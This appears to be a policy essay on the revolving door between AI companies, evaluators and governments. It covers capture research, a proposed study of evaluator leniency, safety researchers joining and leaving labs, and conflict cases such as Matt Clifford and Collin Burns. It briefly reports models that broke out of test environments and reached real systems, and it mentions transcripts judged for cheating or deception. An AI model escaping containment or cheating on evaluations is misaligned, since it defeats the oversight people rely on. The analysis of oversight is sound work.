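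CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that how desirable the revolving door seems can depend on the agency. The studies fit that view. Officials seem most likely to be lenient where one person's decision benefits an identifiable future employer and few people check it. They seem more likely to be tough where outsiders can see their work and many employers want their skills. This is an inference from a handful of American agencies, and nobody has tested it on AI evaluators.

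### Outlook, agendas and lost critics

Influence is harder to measure when it works through people's outlook. A regulator who spends years among industry lawyers may come to share their assumptions without wanting a job from any of them. Researchers call this cultural capture. An article in ProMarket, an online publication about competition and regulation, traced the careers of SEC enforcement lawyers. None of those identified as working in SEC enforcement in 2015 had left to bring traditional lawsuits on behalf of shareholders, and only five of those working there in 2019 had done such work before. The article suggests this may be an example of cultural capture.

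The absence of such moves fits that explanation, but it also fits selection, since lawyers who want to represent shareholders may never apply to the SEC. deHaan and colleagues checked whether lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms were easier on defendants. They found no systematic difference, although they had less data for this test. To show that an AI company changed a researcher's outlook, a study would need to compare the researcher's writing before and after joining, and make the same comparison for similar researchers who did not join.

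Control of an agenda is difficult to study because the evidence is often that something did not happen. The SEC doesn't publish data on companies that it investigated but did not charge, so a lawyer who quietly dropped a case against a future employer's client would not appear in the study by deHaan and colleagues. They tried to address this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which staff would have found hard to drop. If lawyers usually did favours by dropping cases, they might have sought lighter charges in these cases instead, but the outcomes did not differ with press coverage. This is some indirect evidence that lawyers were not dropping cases as favours.

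*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) judged the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), argues that the revolving door has subtle effects that may not suit quantitative analysis. This objection is fair, but critics can't confirm effects that are too subtle to measure, so it is a reason to collect better records rather than to assume that the effects are serious.

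None of these studies measured the loss of an outside critic. Researchers could count a person's public criticisms of a company before and after they joined it, but would also need to know whether other people took up the criticism. If a subject has only a few hundred specialists, others may not take it up quickly.

### A standard for proving regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is a stronger claim than influence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the repeated redirection of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist at Harvard, and David Moss teaches at Harvard Business School. They say that anyone who alleges capture should:

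1. state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
2. show that policy shifted away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry acted intentionally to bring about the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A suspicious career move does not meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that favoured industry, then took a senior job at a regulated company just over a year later. They consider capture plausible but unproven in that case. Showing that the company benefited is not enough either, because almost any rule benefits somebody.

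Even the patent study might fail the third test. Tabakovic and Wollmann measured the public interest by consistent decisions and good patents, and found a shift away from it. They also showed that law firms seek out former examiners and advertise hiring them. But the firms may have wanted only expertise, and the examiners may have become lenient without anyone asking them to. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern as an explicit agreement.

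The main objection to the standard is that if officials can guess what a future employer would like, the industry may get what it wants without doing anything that leaves evidence of intent. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are currently much more common. They also worry that people who diagnose capture too readily recommend abolishing the regulation when a smaller reform would work. They distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system, from weak capture, where the regulation still does more good than harm.

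The standard seems right for a public accusation that an industry has captured an agency, but it is too strict for deciding whether to take a precaution, such as a cooling-off rule that makes officials wait before joining a company they oversaw. A precaution can be worthwhile when the risk is substantial and the burden is small, even if nobody has proved that anything went wrong.

The first difficulty in applying the standard to AI is that people disagree about whether the public interest calls for faster development or more caution. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the aims Congress has written into law. Where no law covers an evaluation, a researcher could use the criteria the evaluator published before testing the model, and check whether it later relaxed them for one company.

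Carpenter and Moss focus on industry but note that other interests, including activists, could also capture regulation. The same three tests therefore apply to a claim that a safety funder has captured a government's AI policy. Critics would have to show both that people the funder supported held government posts and that policy moved away from the public interest.

### What could be measured at AI evaluators

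A patent examiner's decision has legal force, but an AI evaluator usually can't stop a company from releasing a model, so the company has less to gain from a lenient one. A favourable report may still reassure customers and governments. Credit rating agencies are probably a closer comparison, because they are private organisations that sell opinions about companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe research by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, who found that rating analysts gave higher ratings to firms they later worked for. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Kempf found a similar bias among analysts who rated riskier debt, but these analysts were also more accurate overall.

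The toughness hypothesis may also apply to AI. A company that hires an evaluator probably wants someone who is good at making models fail, so finding serious problems is a good way to attract an offer. Describing those problems harshly in public may help less. An ambitious evaluator could therefore test a model very thoroughly but write about it gently. A study that counted only the problems found would miss the gentle wording.

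AI evaluators also produce too few public reports for a study like the one on patents. Teams write the reports, so it is hard to tell who was responsible for a judgement, and companies may redact some of the evidence. But evaluators make many smaller decisions. Staff read transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) and judge whether it cheated, deceived the user or did something dangerous.

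An evaluator could use these judgements to test for leniency:

1. Assign transcripts to staff at random, as the patent office nearly does with applications.
2. Hide the name of the model's developer in a random half of them.
3. Record how often each person flags a problem.
4. Wait until some staff have left, then compare those who joined a certain AI company with colleagues who stayed.

The outcome is the share of that company's transcripts that a person flagged. If future recruits were lenient towards the company, they should have flagged fewer when they could see its name than when they couldn't, and colleagues who stayed should show a smaller difference or none. Because assignment was random, differences between the transcripts can't explain the result. If future recruits were less strict with every company, they would flag fewer transcripts whether or not they could see the name.

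Suppose an evaluator has 40 staff who each judge 400 of the company's transcripts and normally flag 30 percent of them. If four of the staff later join the company, the study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of seven percentage points, slightly smaller than the gap among patent examiners. This calculation assumes that every judgement is independent. With only four recruits, one unusual person could produce much of the gap, so several evaluators would need to pool their results.

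The study would take little extra work, because staff already have to read the transcripts, and the evaluator could publish the result without naming anyone. Some staff might recognise a model from its writing style even with the developer's name hidden, which would lead the study to underestimate any leniency. Staff who knew about the study might also judge more carefully than usual. The study would not detect leniency in the choice of tests or the wording of the final report, where senior staff have the most discretion.

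## Whether safety researchers change AI companies from inside

The studies of patents and enforcement measured how an industry can influence the officials who judge it. Many safety researchers who join AI companies hope for influence in the other direction, by making the company more careful. Their argument for joining has four premises:

1. The company will build powerful AI whether or not they join.
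2. They would do things in the job that the next candidate would not.
3. People in that job can affect the company's decisions.
4. The gains in safety exceed the help they give the company.

Even if all four are true, the researcher might do more good in another job. Let *S* be the safety benefit that the holder of the job produces, and *H* the harm that person does by helping the company to move faster or look more trustworthy. Then

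value of joining = (researcher's *S* − next candidate's *S*) − (researcher's *H* − next candidate's *H*) − value of what the researcher would add elsewhere.

Suppose a researcher would produce a benefit of 10 and a harm of 6, in arbitrary units, while the next candidate would produce 8 and 5. By joining, the researcher adds 2 units of benefit and 1 of harm, a net gain of 1, so any outside work worth more than 1 unit would be better. A researcher who discounts the harm because somebody else would have done the job anyway has to discount the benefit for the same reason.

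### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

When Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked since 2019, he published an unusually full account of this reasoning in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He explained that he would help write the constitution, or model spec, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave.

Carlsmith does not think the ordinary benefits of superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans) currently justify the risk of building it. He thinks a company could justify trying only because somebody else may build it otherwise. Given that there is a race, he thinks the world is better with Anthropic in it, because the company is unusually likely to do useful things that only a leading developer can do well. His examples include studying alarming behaviour in the newest models, sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But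 he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things if they would cripple its business, and is "less sure than I'd like to be" that the company does more good than harm.

A negative answer would not settle the matter for him, since an employee can do good in an organisation that does harm overall. He also raises the doubt that his particular job may not address the greatest danger, which may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, however well written. He gives this argument some weight, but he expects difficult cases between clear obedience and clear disobedience, and thinks his background suits him to work on them. He left his comparison with other jobs out of the essay, so readers can't check the last term of the formula.

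Carlsmith put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any company, including Anthropic, build it now. His move to Anthropic therefore does not show that he considers its work safe.

### Objections and replies

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, disputes that they would build the same systems anyway. Writing to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group whose job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, he argued that OpenAI's push to build larger models had led Google and others to copy it, and that Anthropic was on a similar path. If he is right, each company speeds up the others and cannot treat their behaviour as fixed. Oliver Habryka, who ran offices for AI safety researchers, objected that Anthropic's strategy of gaining influence by building leading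 models depends on trusting its leaders. Without that trust, he thought, the company was only another competitor in an arms race.

A defender can argue that one recruit hardly changes the speed of a company with more than 5,000 employees, but the same recruit will probably have little effect on its decisions either, unless the job is unusual. Carlsmith's job may be unusual, since few people write the document that describes how Claude should behave.

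Ellen also pointed out that some of the listed jobs were in IT support or product engineering. A safety-minded person in such a job will probably do much the same work as anyone else. 80,000 Hours removed one post he had flagged, but he complained that little else had changed.

Safety jobs are harder to dismiss. People who disagreed with Ellen asked whether he wanted companies to fill them with less capable or less worried candidates. He answered that staff could help by narrowing what the systems are for, but doubted that the companies' leaders would allow it. He thought safety work was nearly ceremonial if it could not keep up with the growth of the models. His opponents defended even ceremonial jobs, because insiders can see what is happening, talk to the people building the models and report reckless behaviour. Ellen replied that if these people were not already resisting, he could not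 see when they would.

A researcher can answer this last point by writing down, before starting, which decisions would lead them to protest or resign. Carlsmith did this in part. He would treat losing the freedom to write publicly as a strong reason to leave. He also thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race, but he did not say under what conditions.

Pay can bias a researcher's judgement, particularly when much of it comes as shares. Delaying a model could reduce the value of the shares held by everyone involved in the decision. Carlsmith acknowledged this risk and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. When readers urged him to refuse shares, he said he would accept them for now and might give them up later. He cited the money he could donate, and the freedom and security the money would give him and his family.

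Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares hardly affected the advice they gave inside the company. A critic replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. That is true, but it applies equally to critics who depend on a funder's money or on colleagues' approval. Shares may help a safety researcher persuade colleagues, because advice that would cost the adviser money is harder to dismiss as self-serving.

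When a researcher joins a company, the company also loses an independent critic. Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic, accepts that its large share of safety researchers is a real problem and that he is adding to it. He says this concentration could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to speak against the company. He agreed terms to limit his own loss of independence. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He expects that informal pressure and lack of time could still reduce what he publishes. Readers can compare his later work with the large amount he wrote before he joined.

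Ellen fears that companies use their safety staff to look responsible, which may help them avoid stricter rules and attract idealistic engineers. Carlsmith published his doubts partly so that people would not read too much approval into his move. This is a partial remedy at best, because many people who hear that a well-known writer on AI risk works at Anthropic will not read his long essay.

People also disagree about priorities. Some want researchers to concentrate on slowing or stopping the development of advanced AI, and expect companies to resist, so they prefer to work outside them. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but thinks people must also learn how to make the systems safe. He also thinks companies can strengthen the case for restraint by publishing credible evidence of danger.

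### Why shared opinions are weak evidence

Both sides cite the opinions of company staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. A defender may conclude that safety researchers have made the company's culture more cautious. A critic may notice that most of these researchers also think their employer should keep building AI, and conclude that the company has changed them.

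Neither conclusion follows, because colleagues can agree as a result of selection, influence or a common environment, in which the same events change everyone's mind. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) illustrates selection with two college students, Pat and Lee, who became friends because of recent injuries that also made them gain weight. Someone who knew about the friendship but not the injuries might think that one friend's weight gain had caused the other's.

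Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed that data on who knows whom and what they do usually cannot separate three things: homophily (the tendency of similar people to form ties), contagion (influence between people who have ties), and the effects of people's own characteristics. Separating them requires either strong assumptions about the social process or very good information about the people.

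Shalizi and Thomas showed with simple examples that asymmetries in how people's opinions follow one another cannot identify the cause. Even if new recruits' opinions resemble their managers' earlier opinions more than managers' opinions resemble recruits' earlier ones, the managers may not have influenced the recruits. The two also found that imitation can create a misleading link between a lasting trait and a choice. If a few philosophers happen to join one company and other philosophers copy their friends, philosophers will seem to have a natural preference for that company, although they began with none.

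Better data would help distinguish the explanations. Suppose that 80 percent of a company's safety researchers say the company does more good than harm. For each explanation, the table gives hypothetical percentages for how these researchers would have answered before they joined, and how people who turned down the company's offers would have answered.

| Explanation | Recruits before joining | Recruits two years later | People who declined, two years later |
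|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Influence inside the company | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| An event that changed minds across the field | 40% | 80% | 80% |

Departures can also make opinions more uniform, so the survey would have to follow people who leave. Suppose 100 researchers join and 40 of them think well of the company. SignalFire's retention figure for Anthropic implies that 20 would leave within two years. Even if all 20 were critics, the share of remaining researchers who think well of the company would rise only to 50 percent. At that leaving rate, departures alone could not explain a rise from 40 to 80 percent.

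Comparing people who accept a company's job offer with those who decline could be misleading, because those who accept may already be warming to the company. Non-compete clauses, which delay some Google DeepMind researchers' moves to rivals, allow a fairer comparison. A study could compare the opinions of people who accepted jobs at Anthropic at the same time, some of whom started at once while others are still waiting to start. Prospective shares and conversations with future colleagues could still affect the people who are waiting, so the study would probably understate the company's influence.

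Such a study would not show why working at the company changed someone's mind. Recruits might respond to their colleagues' opinions or to alarming test results from unreleased models. Comparing recruits who see the same results but join teams with different opinions would help separate these causes.

*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, thinks the company's more senior staff are more concerned about the risks. The same caution applies here. Senior staff may know more than their juniors, but they may also have joined when Anthropic was small and attracted mainly people who were already worried.

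### What departing researchers said

Public resignations give some evidence about influence, but they are a skewed sample because researchers who get their way have less reason to leave, and quiet departures don't make the news. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least five notable safety departures or mass statements since 2023. Nobody has counted the arguments that safety staff won inside the companies.

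Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, left the company in May 2024. American Bazaar quoted him as saying that he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He also said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, although in 2023 OpenAI had publicly promised its work a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Few safety researchers will ever have a more senior job or a clearer promise from their employer. His account is one side of a dispute, but it is fairly strong evidence that safety staff had little power over OpenAI's priorities at the time.

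Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI a month earlier. He told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), and that only about 16 remained by August. SignalFire's figures imply that about 18 percent of OpenAI's staff leave each year, a rate at which a group of 30 would lose three or four people in eight months. The loss of about 14 suggests that something specific to these researchers was driving them out. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated. Some of those who left disliked the company's direction, but his figures don't separate them from people who left for other reasons.

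OpenAI's exit terms made it harder for outsiders to learn what former employees thought, because silence under a non-disparagement agreement is not evidence of satisfaction. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive apologised and the company released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic also used to have secret non-disparagement agreements. Carlsmith called this bad, and noted that the company had stopped using them and no longer enforced the old ones.

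The resignations of February 2026 had more varied causes. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* reported that Zoë Hitzig announced her departure from OpenAI in a New York Times essay whose title compared the company's mistakes to Facebook's. She objected mainly to the decision to put advertising in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, told colleagues that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wanted work that fitted his values better and wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not say that Anthropic had rejected any specific advice.

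Some researchers leave one company because they expect to do better work at another. Leike went to Anthropic, and Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, joined his team there in January 2026. These moves may reduce the influence of safety staff at one company and increase it at the other, so they don't show whether working inside AI companies is worthwhile in general.

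Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 drew far more attention than any of these, though he was not a safety researcher. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduced his posts, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had joined Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, and he thought its efforts were sincere. But he had come to believe that without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people.

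Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that Coxon considered Anthropic the most responsible of the companies. He left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. This makes it hard to accuse him of trying to raise the company's value, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

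Coxon's resignation is poor evidence that Anthropic ignores its safety staff, because he did not describe trying to change a decision and failing. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel obliged to race because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. If so, Anthropic already has worried employees and hiring more may change little, which would weaken the case for joining. Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and said that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

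Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before he explained his decision on September 11 in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He described a dilemma among safety researchers at AI companies. If they stop, less conscientious people may replace them, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He thought competition pushed every leading company to spend too little on safety, and that the public would not support limits on AI progress unless it could see what was happening inside the companies. He was joining METR to help show that independent checks are possible.

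Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR at about the same time. According to *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he wrote that he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but thought the risks had become too high. At METR he planned to study why attempts to align AI systems with human intentions fail, and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

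Benton and Engels had both left their companies before Coxon resigned, although news reports presented the three departures together. Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more, so it influenced when he published his reasons but not his decision to leave. METR was also recruiting heavily in 2026. Benton and Engels both judged that they could do more from outside. Their judgement is useful evidence because each knew a company's safety work at first hand, but colleagues who knew the same work and stayed presumably judged otherwise.

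### Attempts to change a company's decision

Alex Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind is a well-documented case of inside pressure failing. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, Turner describes trying to stop Google from signing an AI agreement with the Pentagon without stronger limits. He lobbied senior colleagues, including the chief scientist Jeff Dean, and drafted red lines and oversight rules, which experts in military and surveillance law reviewed. He also messaged the chief executive directly. Google signed the deal, and Turner resigned.

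According to Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, about 600 Google employees reportedly opposed the agreement. Turner discussed the possibility that the Pentagon would have refused his rules even if Google had adopted them. Employees may therefore persuade their company and still not change the outcome.

Google's staff had succeeded in a similar dispute in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and some resigned. Google then told employees it would not renew the contract. This is good evidence that pressure from employees can change a company's decision, because Google had been doing the work and stopped after the protest. But it took a broad protest, and the dispute was about military work, not the loss of control over advanced AI that most worries safety researchers.

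In November 2023, OpenAI's staff forced the board to reverse its dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and he was back within five days. Two of the directors who then left the board had ties to AI safety organisations. Employees had great power when nearly all of them wanted the same thing, but a small safety team can't threaten departures on that scale.

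Coxon's resignation may have affected policy as well as public opinion. Four days later, on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. As 凤凰网 reported, the company also promised outside evaluators permanent access to its models, at the same level as its own staff. According to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post, and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown increased it further.

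The timing is consistent with Coxon's resignation having influenced Anthropic, but other causes are plausible. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments that summer and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies had already paused some evaluations while they added safeguards, and Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Amodei may also have been planning his essay before Coxon resigned. A dated draft, or messages showing when Anthropic decided to offer the access, could show whether the resignation made a difference.

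Carlsmith's own work may be a more direct test of what a safety researcher can change from inside. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, in January 2026, about two months after he joined, and the acknowledgements list him among the contributors. Measuring his effect would require the draft from before he joined, his proposed revisions, and some idea of what his colleagues would have written without him.

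## Conflicts of interest when officials and evaluators change jobs

An outsider would need drafts and internal messages to find out how much Carlsmith changed Claude's constitution. Identifying a conflict of interest usually takes only a job title, some dates and a list of shareholdings, because the conflict depends on the person's position. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict in that company's case even if she would have ruled the same way without the shares.

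Saying that someone has a conflict of interest doesn't mean they have acted badly, so a record of honest decisions doesn't refute it. The case for precautions is that these conflicts sometimes affect judgement, as they did among the patent examiners who favoured their future employers.

### Actual, potential and perceived conflicts

A person has an actual conflict when a private interest bears on a duty they have now. For example, an official may be discussing a job with an AI company while deciding how to test its models. The conflict is only potential if an official in the same talks works on farm subsidies but may transfer to AI policy next year. A perceived conflict arises when a reasonable outsider would suspect a private interest that is absent or too weak to matter, such as when an official has sold all her shares in a former employer but the public doesn't know.

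The word "reasonable" matters because without it, anyone could create a perceived conflict by complaining. But officials can't dismiss perceived conflicts as misunderstandings, because outsiders rarely see how an official reached a decision and have to judge partly by the official's position.

The remedies differ in how much they cost the person and the employer, and a mild conflict doesn't justify a severe one.

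| Situation | Remedy it usually justifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Potential conflict | Disclosure | Somebody has to notice when the person's duties change |
| Perceived conflict | Disclosure with an explanation, and recusal from the most sensitive decisions | Some critics will not believe the explanation |
| Actual conflict affecting a small part of the job | Recusal, or sale of the shares | The person still knows confidential things |
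| Fresh inside knowledge or contacts after leaving a post | A cooling-off period | The person may lose pay or turn down public work in the first place |
| Actual conflict affecting most of the job | Refusal of the post, or giving up the other one | The employer loses the person's expertise |

Recusal, or taking no part in a decision, works well for a single contract or grant but is hard to apply to an organisation's general direction. For example, the chair of a research agency can leave the room when the board discusses one company, but she can't easily stay out of deciding how much the agency should spend on AI.

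### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur, wrote the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and was an unpaid adviser to the prime minister on AI until 2025. He had also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research, since 2022. In *Matt Clifford*, an answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Clark (2025) said that the government had published the safeguards Clifford agreed for the adviser's post.

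On September 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that Clifford would become its managing director of international affairs. The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic* reported that he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, as part of a policy team of 70. He planned to remain chair of ARIA. Clifford said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

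The government had known of Clifford's plan for a month. In a letter to Parliament, the science minister later explained that officials learned of it on July 31 and assessed whether he could stay (McDonald, 2026). In August they agreed safeguards with the department's most senior civil servant. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic, and the company was not to gain from information he had obtained through ARIA.

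Two MPs objected. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government on September 4. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the new job a global lobbying role and the combination of roles a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, asked in its *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) whether officials had considered how the arrangement would look to the public. He also asked them to publish their assessment.

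Clifford had already announced that he would give up the chair when Byrne wrote on September 7. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, noted that the Guardian described him as forced out by pressure from senior MPs, and that the facts fit both accounts. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, reported that Onwurah called the decision right but said important questions remained.

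Clifford had an actual conflict of interest, regardless of his conduct. He owed a duty to ARIA, a public body that funds a good deal of AI research, while Anthropic was paying him to manage its relations with governments, including the British one. Neither Onwurah nor Byrne accused him of using ARIA to help Anthropic, and McDonald's letter mentions no decision that did.

It is harder to judge whether the August safeguards were good enough. Anthropic had told the press that Clifford would stay out of "any Anthropic-related business" at ARIA. That phrase doesn't cover decisions that would help Anthropic without involving it, such as funding research the company could use or turning down a rival's proposal. McDonald described the August terms more broadly, but they still relied on somebody recognising in advance which decisions might benefit the company.

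Clifford agreed to stay until November 6 while the government looked for a successor, and the department tightened the terms for those two months. It ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic. Clifford had to avoid decisions about the wider AI sector that might help Anthropic disproportionately, and to make sure that nobody could see his position as supporting the company's fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. The earlier, looser terms had applied when Clifford meant to stay indefinitely, and it is hard to see why that called for weaker safeguards than a two-month stay.

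McDonald still expressed confidence in the safeguards, though he asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the process. In his letter, he gave the date officials learned of Clifford's intention but not the date the job talks began. Anyone checking for leniency towards a future employer would need to know when the talks began, because Clifford was already chairing ARIA during them.

Defenders of the arrangement could say that the department acted as a careful employer should. It learned of the job before the public did, assessed the conflict and imposed conditions. Losing Clifford was also a real drawback, because he had led the agency's board from the start. But his case is fairly easy to decide, because he had just completed his first full term and many people could chair a research agency without working for an AI company.

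### Collin Burns and the American testing centre

Collin Burns lost the top job at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) after four days in April 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Few people outside the companies have that experience, and CAISI's main work is testing the companies' models.

Accounts differ on whether the government removed Burns as director or withdrew its offer before he had finished joining. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cited a Washington Post report that the government had asked him to resign. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cited unnamed sources who said that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the steps to join. A department official thanked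 him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

If Burns still owned shares in either company, he would have had an actual conflict of interest whenever CAISI tested that company's models. Even if he owned none, outsiders could have wondered whether he would favour former colleagues or hope to rejoin them. Any Anthropic shares would have been harder to sell than usual because they were not yet trading on a stock exchange.

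But the department did not publicly cite a conflict of interest as its reason, and there was an obvious political one. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Mitchell noted that hiring Burns would have been significant because of this dispute.

The two explanations would leave different evidence. An ethics official worried about conflicts would have asked Burns about shares and future job plans, proposed recusals, and raised the same concerns about OpenAI. Someone worried about politics would have cared mainly about Anthropic, and recusal would not have satisfied them. Ethics paperwork or internal messages might settle the question. On the public evidence, the quarrel is the more likely reason, but nobody has shown this, or that Burns would have been biased.

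His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research. He had no comparable tie to a leading AI company. Axios reported in July that he was resigning after three months.

In November the centre, which the government had renamed, still had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report, described an agency that had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that this would lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others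 thought that it might bring more money and attention. Pressure from its own government can threaten an agency's independence even if it hires nobody who has worked at an AI company.

### Comparing the two errors

If a government appoints someone with a conflict of interest, it may get biased decisions or lose public trust in sound ones, but if it turns the person away, it may get a less able official. The first error is easier to see, because a reporter can find an official's former employer in minutes, while dangerous behaviour that a better-qualified director would have noticed goes unreported.

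A rough calculation helps to show when recusal is worthwhile. Suppose that the best candidate for a post would do 30 units more good than the next best, who has no conflict. There is a 20 percent chance that the conflict will distort an important decision, at a cost of 100 units. Appointing the best candidate without safeguards is then worth

30 − (0.20 × 100) = 10 units

more than appointing the runner-up. Now suppose that recusal cuts the chance of distortion to 5 percent, and that somebody no better than the runner-up handles the work from which the candidate withdraws. If that is a fifth of the job, the advantage becomes

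(30 × 0.8) − (0.05 × 100) = 19 units.

If recusal covers three-fifths of the job, the advantage falls to (30 × 0.4) − 5 = 7 units, less than with no recusal.

The numbers are invented, but they show why recusal suits some posts better than others. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a CAISI director who stayed out of everything involving OpenAI and Anthropic would miss much of the centre's most important work. Selling any shares and promising not to return to either company for some years would have suited Burns better, because these steps reduce the conflict without removing him from the tests. The centre could also have had a second official review his decisions about his former employers.

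The need for expertise was a weaker justification in Clifford's case. A testing centre needs a director or senior staff who know how companies build and test their models, while an agency that funds work ranging from neurotechnology to climate science can choose a chair from many fields. Clifford also had a stronger conflict of interest, because he was keeping a paid job with the company, whereas Burns had left his.

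### Former officials at AI companies

People on both sides of American politics have complained about officials joining AI companies. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on March 1, 2026 that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative campaign group, reported that the post drew nearly 60 million views. Sacks was responding to a 2024 interview in which the investor Marc Andreessen said that Biden officials had wanted two or three large companies to dominate AI under government control.

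Some former Biden officials joined Anthropic, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI safety institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. But the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, counted more former Biden officials at OpenAI than at Anthropic. Its count covers officials of all kinds, so it doesn't show where the AI specialists went.

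By October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were also hiring people who had worked for Trump. *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, counted at least two at Anthropic and at least three at OpenAI. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, joined Anthropic's board in February. Sihao Huang, who had led the AI team at the White House science office, became Anthropic's head of frontier computing strategy in September. Thomas Lind, who had worked on AI policy for the national cyber director, joined OpenAI's national security team.

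| Company | Former Biden officials (Revolving Door Project, August 2026) | Former Trump officials (财联社, October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | At least 3 |
| Anthropic | 14 | At least 2 |
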